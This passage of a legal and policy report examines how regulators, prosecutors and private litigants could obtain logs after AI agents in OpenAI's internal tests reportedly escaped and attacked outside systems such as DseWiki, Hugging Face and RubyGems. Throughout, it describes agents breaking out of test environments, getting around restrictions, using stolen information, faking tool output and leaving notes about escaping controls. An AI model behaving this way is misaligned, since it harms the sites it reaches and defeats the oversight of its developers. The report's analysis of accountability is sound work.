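OpenAI's agents flooded DseWiki during an internal test, not while serving a customer. An Austrian court could send an order to OpenAI's EU office, but the company would have a strong objection, because the Regulation covers only data about services offered in the EU. An internal test is not such a service, even though OpenAI sells other products to millions of Europeans. Production orders must also identify a user or account, unless their purpose is to find out who the user is.

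The British agreement is similarly limited to data that a company holds as a provider to the public. The CLOUD Act would also prohibit an order for OpenAI's own test logs, because the order would target a company incorporated in the United States.

| Record | Customer's hosted agent: EU order | Customer's hosted agent: British order | Internal test agent: either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder and payment details | Yes | Yes, with other data | No customer |
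| Connection times | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model version used for each call | Probably, as traffic data | Probably | No |
| Prompts, outputs, tool calls and stored reasoning | Covered, but US law may block disclosure | Yes | No |
| Safety alerts about the account | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Training records, version history and staff messages | Probably not | Probably not | No |

The entries for a customer's agent assume that the company counts as a provider, that it still has the data and that the order meets the other conditions. Even then, the orders mainly reach records of what one customer's agent did. They are much less useful for showing why the model behaved that way or what the developer's staff knew about earlier incidents.

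Authorities may sometimes be able to get records of internal tests from a developer's cloud host. A developer that rents servers is the host's customer, and the EU rules let an authority approach a host directly if contacting the customer could harm the investigation. This could work for a French developer that stored its test logs with a cloud company in Ireland. It would probably fail for OpenAI, because a host renting servers to an American company in the United States is not offering that service in the EU.

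OpenAI could still choose to hand over its test logs. If it refused, investigators would be back to MLA.

### Privacy and sovereignty

Critics of the original EU proposal objected that it gave companies the job of reviewing foreign orders, which courts had done before. Under the new system, no judge in the country receiving the order has to approve it, and the company, which has ten days to respond, may be the only one outside the issuing state to see it.

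Salgado and colleagues explain that the company receives a certificate instead of the order. The certificate leaves out the summary of the case and the reasons for thinking the order proportionate, so a company could not tell whether an authority was seeking six months of an agent's activity to investigate a single login. The authorities in the company's state do get this information where notification is required, but the exception for local offences and residents means they do not review what may be a large share of cases.

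Defenders can reply that a judge in the issuing state must approve any order for content, on the same conditions as in a domestic case. The authority must also tell the person whose data it obtained, and that person can challenge the order in court. The authority can delay telling them to protect the investigation. These protections work better for email accounts than for agents. The log of the importer's agent would contain the names and bookings of the freight company's customers, who might never learn that police in Lisbon had read them.

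Unlike MLA, the Regulation also lets a suspect ask for an order. If prosecutors had obtained only part of the agent's log, the importer's lawyer could ask the Portuguese authorities to order the rest, which might show that the agent had ignored an instruction to stay off password-protected sites.

Privacy groups raised a similar objection to the CLOUD Act, which lets foreign police read messages held in the United States without convincing an American judge that there is probable cause. The Act's defenders cite its ban on targeting Americans, its requirement for independent oversight and the review of each agreement every five years. But the US government decides whether a country's safeguards are good enough, and nobody can challenge that decision in court.

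Governments also object to foreign authorities giving orders to companies on their territory. Shurson argues that an order for a copy of data is unlikely to amount to unlawful intervention, because it pressures a company rather than trying to change another state's policy. Shurson would still require the investigating state to have jurisdiction over both the crime and the company, and to hold back where another state has the stronger claim. Without such limits, a country that claims the right to order foreign companies to produce their logs would find it hard to object when China sends the same kind of order to a developer in Paris.

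## Regulators, incident reports and demands for information

Regulators can demand a developer's records without naming a crime. Police in Vienna who wanted the logs of the agents that flooded DseWiki would need to be investigating an offence, and orders sent directly to companies probably do not cover internal tests. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, can ask how an agent got out of a test and fine the company for an incomplete answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to answer such demands, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the tests.

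### Two duties to report

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning and quick corrective measures among the purposes of Article 73. The rules on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 can have little effect before then.

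An incident is serious if a malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Commission reads "indirectly" broadly in its draft guidance on Article 73. Latham & Watkins give the example of a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a doctor relies on it.

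A break-in alone is not one of the four outcomes. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, partly fills this gap by setting a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
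| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so a five-day period would have ended on 25 July. The period never starts if the company doesn't discover its model's involvement.

Signatories also promise to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years, far longer than the 30 days developers normally keep API logs. But the promise covers only what a company gathers about an incident it has recognised. In the freight case, nobody at the American company would have had a reason to save the log of an overwritten booking.

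### What the AI Office can demand

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now require documents and examine a model. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported that it can also question staff and order changes. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or supplying incomplete information.

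Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market there. The AI Office can send its questions to that representative without making a mutual legal assistance (MLA) request or going through an American judge.

Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not restrict a model's availability in Europe. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office could ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act supports Soares, but the penalty for ignoring such a request is a fine, which gives Scannell's view some support. Withdrawing a model from sale would also not stop its developer from testing it in California.

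Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. According to Agence Europe, only 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety before the new powers took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. OpenAI said it could need months to search its data, and METR's investigators needed AI to review their transcripts. If OpenAI handed over everything the AI Office is entitled to see, the office would also need AI to review it.

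The Commission has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It could help in cases like DseWiki, where people inside OpenAI knew about the incident weeks before the public did.

### The first reports

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. On 26 August, Borak (2026) wrote in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia its first demands for information. According to Constantin, one subject was whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

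It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters as reporting that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the Commission had received a report. Regnier would not give its date. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Next Web's article appeared first, so a filing made after Euractiv's article cannot explain the contradiction, and one of the outlets may have misunderstood the Commission. The filing date matters because the agents had left the wiki by early July, and a September report would be hard to call prompt if OpenAI's staff had known since the summer.

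OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the DseWiki incident. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. A moderator spent many hours deleting pages, but that probably doesn't count as serious harm to property.

On 11 September independent researchers alleged that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the allegations. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

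Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is reasonable if the agents only fetched public packages. But if they tried to break into the registry and failed, the problem is the definition, because it depends on the harm that resulted. The AI Office would want to know about a failed attack on a registry that programmers worldwide rely on.

### From questions to a possible investigation

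OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin, the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October and adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

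The Commission sent a second round of questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). Regnier refused to publish the number of incidents, so other victims could not use the answers to find out whether they were on the list.

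On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The AI Office has not found either company in breach of the Act.

The AI Office's powers began four months before this report. In that time, which is short by the standards of mutual legal assistance (MLA), it has received answers from companies about their internal tests. Prosecutors would struggle to get such answers at all. But the answers are the companies' own accounts, and the public does not know whether the AI Office has asked for the underlying logs.

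### Does the Act cover a test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this puts the break-in outside the reporting rules, because OpenAI had not released the research model, the test was internal, and Article 55 applies to developers of models that are on the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reaches a similar view from the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and a "provider" is somebody who puts a model on the market.

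The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. One of the Act's recitals gives the first point some support. It excludes a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also concludes that the Act may cover models that companies never release. The argument would work well for an unreleased model that writes the code of a commercial product, but less well for one that is only tested on hacking.

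黃 reports a different argument from an unnamed Commission official. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act could apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, and Hugging Face has customers in the EU. This is sensible as policy, since it makes no difference to the people an escaped agent harms whether its developer had released it, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and OpenAI was not trying to supply the model to anyone.

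Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions is a poor match for an agent that accidentally escapes onto the internet. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data.

The Commission also told Soares that the duty to manage a model's systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, releasing a model could bring its earlier testing under the Act. Testing would still fall outside the Act if the developer never releases the model, as with the research model in the Hugging Face case.

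In October, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents might not be. There is good reason to agree. One of the two models in the test was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU, OpenAI already had duties for it. The safeguards were weaker in the test, but it would be odd if a developer could escape those duties by switching safeguards off. If OpenAI had used only the research model, the Commission would have had to rely on one of its more doubtful arguments.

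A company can report an incident as a precaution, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that doing so is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI's decision to report the incident therefore does not by itself show that the company was at fault.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing incidents case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption really is that broad. As a quicker remedy, Küsters suggests that the Commission explain in guidance or in the Code of Practice how developers should report incidents from tests. Guidance could not override Article 2(8) if the EU's courts sided with the developers, but companies would know what the AI Office expects in the meantime.

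### The American states

State officials in the United States moved faster than the AI Office. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had sent OpenAI their preservation letter. Stan reported that it also covered any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's controls. Such a letter puts the company on notice to keep its records, so a court could penalise it for destroying them later, but it does not entitle the states to see them.

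Alabama's subpoena and California's lawsuit rest on general laws about consumer protection and public nuisance. These laws apply whether or not a developer has released the model, so OpenAI cannot avoid them by claiming an exemption for testing. But the states have to show a deceptive practice or harm to the public, while the AI Office can start by asking questions.

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that all three laws define the term identically and that the Hugging Face break-in arguably falls outside that definition.

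Three of the four categories in the definition require actual harm, from bodily injury at the low end to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, at the high end. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have met the first part of this last category, because they got around restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. Alternatively, the agents might have been looking for any way to finish the task, without hiding what they were doing. They arguably met the second part, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills and not deception. Arnold and Llerena consider the third part the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in caused little financial loss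 and no injuries.

They wrote in July, before METR found that agents had faked some of their tools' output. That finding might strengthen the case for deception, but it would not by itself show that the agents had meant to deceive OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether to report, although reports are meant to help the authorities find that out. A required report need contain little more than a date and a short summary, so an investigator abroad who obtained one would mainly learn that something had happened and whom to ask about it.

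### Who has to tell a foreign victim?

The AI Act and the three state laws all direct reports to the regulator's own side of the border.

| Law | Who receives the report | Does the developer have to tell a foreign victim? | Does anyone have to tell a foreign regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No | Not outside the EU |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Authorities where the incident occurred in the EU | No | Not outside the EU |
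| California | Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| New York | A state office | No | No |
| Illinois | A state agency | No | No |

California has one partial exception, for incidents that create an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must report these within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction. Kenyan police could argue that they qualify when the danger is in Kenya, but a developer could comply by calling the police in San Francisco.

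If the American company in the freight case found that its model had helped to overwrite the bookings, and judged the missed ships to be serious harm to property, it would have 15 days to report to the AI Office. Nobody would have to tell the Kenyan authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU governments to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it. Without such an agreement, the AI Office could know why the freight company lost its bookings while Kenyan police were still looking for the server in Singapore.

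California's law lets state officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States and its close allies should share selected information about AI incidents, which would help a close ally such as Britain sooner than a country such as Kenya.

Data protection law requires some companies to inform victims, but the duty usually falls on the company that lost the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If an agent copied customer records from a Polish shop, the shop would have to notify its customers. The agent's developer would have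 no such duty unless it was also responsible for the data.

OpenAI notified many organisations about its agents' activity, although none of the laws in the table clearly required this. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what to report, when and how, when an AI system breaks out.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI by July 2025. Most countries where harm occurs therefore cannot demand a report under their own law and depend on a foreign regulator being willing to share one.

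### How regulators share evidence

Regulators in older fields have built ways of sharing evidence that avoid MLA. The busiest is probably in securities, where around 130 financial regulators have signed a memorandum of understanding that their international organisation, IOSCO, drew up in 2002. To join, each must show that it can obtain bank and trading records for a foreign regulator. Signatories cannot refuse to help just because the conduct would be legal in their own country. They made 56 requests under the memorandum in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s.

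The system works partly because its members all investigate much the same things, such as insider trading, and each expects to need the others' help one day. It might be useful in an AI case if an agent manipulated share prices or a listed developer misled its investors, but it would not help a freight company whose bookings disappeared.

Consumer protection is a closer match. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer regulator, use its own powers to gather evidence for foreign agencies. By 2019 the FTC had answered more than 130 requests for information from over 30 foreign agencies and issued more than 115 compulsory demands for documents or testimony on their behalf. Those totals are modest for 13 years, especially compared with the securities figures, but a foreign regulator can get an American company's records this way without a criminal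 case.

The FTC can help even if the conduct would not break American law, so a request would avoid the dual criminality problem. The foreign investigation must concern fraud, deception or practices much like those the FTC polices. A Kenyan consumer agency could perhaps argue that the Brazilian firm sold an agent without reasonable security, or that the American company exaggerated how safe its model was. The FTC must also consider whether many people were harmed and whether helping would be against the American public interest. Its authority under the Act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

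The FTC may be less willing to help European regulators than it used to be. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned American technology companies that they could break US law if they weakened Americans' privacy or security to satisfy European or British rules. However, an inquiry into an agent's break-in would not require companies to weaken those protections.

Data protection authorities often run joint investigations. After hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating site for people seeking affairs, regulators in Canada and Australia investigated the company together in 2015 and 2016, and the FTC cooperated with them. Each could then act under its own law. There seem to be no reliable worldwide figures for how often such authorities exchange evidence.

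The AI Office would be an obvious member of a similar network for AI incidents, but few countries outside the EU have a regulator with comparable powers over the same companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical skill to interpret an agent's logs but no legal power to demand them.

### What Europe collected from Clearview AI

Obtaining records and imposing a fine are of limited use if the company can ignore the regulator's decision. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service, which it sold mainly to police forces. Its case is the best available test of whether European regulators can enforce decisions against an AI company with no office in Europe, although Clearview does not develop AI agents.

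| Regulator | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying with the first decision | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU penalties alone come to €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so a foreign regulator has little to seize unless the company keeps money or property outside the US. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint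 against the company and its managers, hoping that the threat of arrest in Europe would work better than fines.

The British case also shows how long a company can contest jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, investigated Clearview jointly with its Australian counterpart and fined it in May 2022. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed that the service was connected with monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which would normally bring a foreign company under British data protection law. But the tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview's customers were by then all foreign police and security agencies or their contractors, and it considered those customers' activities outside the law's scope.

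The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for foreign states' activities did not extend to a private company selling them a service, and it sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal. Nearly three and a half years after the fine, the regulator had established jurisdiction but had no final ruling that Clearview had broken the law.

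OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder than Clearview to ignore a European regulator. Both have subsidiaries in Dublin and many paying customers in the EU, and they would put that business at risk if they refused to pay a fine. The Clearview cases are a better guide to what would happen with a small developer such as the Brazilian firm, or with the publisher of an open-weight model who sells nothing in Europe.

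### Washington and the fine on X

A large company with business in Europe may still have its home government's support. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X and Elon Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and on 24 September 2026 the US Department of Justice applied to intervene on their side. The department described the case as the first challenge to a fine under the Act to reach the court.

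The department accuses the Commission of stretching its authority to reach American companies that are neither present nor operating in its jurisdiction. It objects specifically to whom the Commission treated as the "provider" of X. The Commission held Musk and several companies jointly liable, and referred to the turnover of the whole group that Musk ultimately controls. The department argues that this ignores the legal separation between a company and its owners, and that it included American companies with no connection to X's services.

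X offers its service to millions of Europeans, so the general accusation about jurisdiction looks weak. The objection to combining separate companies is more serious, although EU competition law has long treated companies under common control as a single undertaking.

The outcome could affect fines under the AI Act, which also bases the largest ones on a provider's worldwide turnover. OpenAI and Anthropic each consist of several companies, so if the court defines the provider narrowly, either developer might argue that the AI Office could count only the turnover of the company that supplies the model. But the two Acts define a provider differently, so a ruling on X would not automatically apply to an AI developer.

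The US government's position also matters before any fine is imposed. The Justice Department had already refused to help the French investigation of X. If OpenAI or Anthropic declined to give its test logs to the AI Office, European officials would find it hard to get them through the Justice Department while it was opposing the Commission in court.

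## Civil claims and court-ordered disclosure

A victim can still sue and ask a judge to order disclosure if no police force or regulator takes up the case. Many civil claims require only carelessness, so it matters less that nobody intended a break-in. HSF Kramer, a law firm, thinks claims for losses caused by an agent may raise fewer conceptual difficulties than criminal charges, because courts can apply the familiar tests of duty, breach and causation. In the firm's view, courts have not yet tested whether a company is automatically liable for a rogue agent, as an employer can be for an employee who breaks the law on the job.

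### Where to sue, and under which law

If the freight company were in Rotterdam instead of Kenya, the EU's regulation on civil jurisdiction, known as Brussels I Recast, would let it sue in Portugal, where the furniture company that deployed the agent is based. Article 7(2) also allows a suit in the place where the harmful event occurred. Since 1976 the EU's Court of Justice has read this to mean either the place of the act that caused the damage or the place where the direct damage occurred, so the freight company could also sue in Rotterdam. Later financial effects don't count, so a parent company in Hamburg could not sue there just because its profits fell.

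For defendants outside the EU, the regulation mostly leaves jurisdiction to national law. Dutch courts accept a claim if the harmful event occurred in the Netherlands, so the freight company could probably sue the American and Brazilian companies in Rotterdam too. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets French claimants sue foreigners in France solely because the claimants are French, but courts elsewhere often refuse to enforce a judgment if that was the only basis for jurisdiction. The American company's terms of service may require its customers to bring claims in a Californian court or in arbitration, but the freight company never agreed to those terms.

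A second EU regulation, Rome II, decides which country's law governs the claim. Under Article 4, it is normally the law of the country where the direct damage occurred, here the Netherlands, even if the defendant is American. If both parties live in the same country, or the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country, that country's law applies instead. Article 5 has a separate rule for product liability, which looks first to the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there.

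The court hearing the case applies its own rules of evidence and procedure, because Rome II does not cover them. Courts in Lisbon and Rotterdam might both apply Dutch law to the overwritten bookings and still differ on how much of the agent's log the defendant must hand over. A victim with a choice of courts should therefore compare their disclosure rules first.

### The new Product Liability Directive

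The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive expressly includes software, and its recitals include AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied in the course of a business.

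Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant faced with thousands of pages of tool calls.

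Article 10 then requires the court to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

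A developer that withholds an agent's log therefore risks losing on the question of defect. The outcome is less clear if the company had already deleted the log under its ordinary 30-day policy, because the log is no longer at its disposal. The claimant would probably have to argue that the missing log made proof excessively difficult.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive also lets victims sue the company that imports the product into the EU market and any representative the manufacturer has authorised there. The Dublin subsidiary of an American developer might qualify as an importer if it supplies the agent to European customers. A small Brazilian firm that sells directly from its website may have no importer or representative, which leaves the victim with a defendant in Brazil. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

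The Directive's main limit is that only human beings can claim. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. The freight company could not claim, because it is a company and the data it lost was business data. The Directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help 5,000 people who each lost €200 to unauthorised payments made by an agent.

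Agents under test are another gap, because Article 11 exempts manufacturers from liability if they prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Even if DseWiki's operator were a private person who had lost hobby data, and the flood had come in 2027, OpenAI could still argue that the agents were part of an internal test.

### Evidence in the United States

A European court can order a party to produce documents wherever they are. If the log belongs to an American company that is not a party, or that ignores the order, the claimant needs help from an American court.

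Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, a court in one member country sends a letter of request to another country's central authority. In the United States, this is an office in the Justice Department's Civil Division. A government lawyer asks the company to cooperate and, if it refuses, applies to a federal judge. The United States may refuse a request that falls outside the work of its courts or would prejudice its sovereignty or security. It may not refuse merely because American law would not allow the underlying claim, so there is no equivalent of the dual criminality requirement. Requests commonly take several months and sometimes more than a year, and the claimant must first persuade the home court to send one.

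The alternative is a US statute, section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which lets a claimant's lawyer go straight to a federal court. The application must satisfy three conditions:

- The person or company with the evidence resides or "is found" in that court's district.
- The evidence is for use in a proceeding before a foreign or international tribunal.
- The applicant is that tribunal or an "interested person", which includes a party to the case.

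In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the foreign case need not have begun, as long as it is within reasonable contemplation. It also listed factors for the judge to weigh, including whether the foreign court would welcome the help, whether the applicant is trying to evade that country's limits on gathering evidence, and whether the request is too intrusive. A request is also weaker if the company is already a party abroad, since the foreign court can then order disclosure itself. The judge can refuse a request even if it meets the statute's conditions. AMD won the legal argument in the Supreme Court, but the trial court then refused its request for Intel's documents.

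Given the first factor, the freight company could sue the Portuguese furniture company in Rotterdam and ask a judge in San Francisco to order the American company, as a third party, to hand over its records. Judges often grant straightforward applications within weeks, but a company that contests one can delay it for months, and appeals take even longer. The order can require employees to testify as well as produce documents.

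A private litigant may get records sooner than a prosecutor using mutual legal assistance, because the litigant does not have to wait for a central authority in either country or show probable cause. The Justice Department also does not decide whether the application goes to court.

Civil courts can also stop companies from deleting logs. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order covered new logs until late September. OpenAI later had to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. A precise letter from a victim's lawyer may save a log before any lawsuit, because it puts an American company on notice, just as the letter from the state attorneys general put OpenAI on notice.

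Prosecutors still have an important advantage, because American courts have read the 1986 Electronic Communications Privacy Act as forbidding providers to give civil litigants the content of customers' communications. If the Act covers an AI company's API, a prosecutor with a warrant could get the prompts and outputs from the provider, but the freight company could not. The freight company could still use section 1782 to get the account holder's name, as people often do to identify anonymous internet users. It could then ask the account holder for a copy of the log or for consent to its release.

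The Act protects customers' communications, and a developer's own tests involve no customer. Section 1782 may therefore be the best way to compel disclosure of the internal test logs that the EU's e-Evidence orders and the CLOUD Act agreements probably do not cover.

### One log, two claimants

Imagine that an American company starts selling a shipping agent in 2027 through a subsidiary in Dublin. A Portuguese furniture company uses it to compare prices. The agent logs in to a Rotterdam freight company's site and overwrites a week of bookings, including a delivery of oxygen to a patient's home. The patient ends up in hospital, the freight company loses €80,000, and both need the log of the same two days.

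| | Patient | Freight company |
|---|---|---|
| Can use the Product Liability Directive | Yes | No |
| Has to prove | Defect, damage and causation | Fault, damage and causation |
| Route to the log in a Dutch court | Article 9, after showing a plausible claim | Dutch procedural law, for specific data it can identify |
| If the defendant withholds the log | The court presumes a defect | The judge may draw conclusions but does not have to |
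| Section 1782 | Available, but expensive | Available, and more affordable |

The patient has the stronger legal position. The patient could use the hospital's records and the freight company's account of the overwritten delivery to sue the Dublin subsidiary, as the importer, and ask for the log. The subsidiary might reply that only its parent in California has it. The Directive does not specify whether a parent's records are at a subsidiary's disposal, so the patient should sue both companies if the Dutch court will accept jurisdiction. The GDPR also entitles the patient to a free copy of their personal data, normally within a month. The copy might include the lines of the log that mention the patient, but probably not the model's reasoning about the booking form.

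The freight company has to show that somebody was careless, and it may not know whom to blame until it has read the log. Since 2025 Dutch law has given parties a fairly broad right to inspect specific data about their legal dispute, including data a third party holds. The company could use that right to seek data from the Portuguese customer, if the Dutch court has jurisdiction over that customer, and could use section 1782 to seek data from the American developer. With €80,000 at stake, it can probably justify the Dutch request but might hesitate over the American one.

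### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that the agents had not attacked, filed the first private lawsuit over the July 2026 attack. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September, seven weeks before California did. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

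*Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. Only the owner or lessee of the affected system or data can sue under that law, so LASST sued under a separate unfair competition law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this is a serious basis for standing, though OpenAI can dispute the facts.

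LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which since January 2026 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes an obvious defence but does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". LASST's strongest evidence is probably that OpenAI resumed the tests two days after finding that agents controlled an internal server, though the company can reply that it did not yet understand what the agents were doing.

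The complaint also quotes reasoning in which some agents recognised that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". As in a criminal case, this reasoning helps prove OpenAI's own knowledge only if the court attributes an agent's reasoning to its developer.

LASST is asking for an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, and for its legal fees. It is not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot recover under the unfair competition law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling was publicly known by early December 2026.

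The disclosure stage could matter more to investigators than the injunction. Much of the complaint is based on reports that OpenAI and METR had already published. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, LASST could demand security alerts and staff messages, and question employees under oath.

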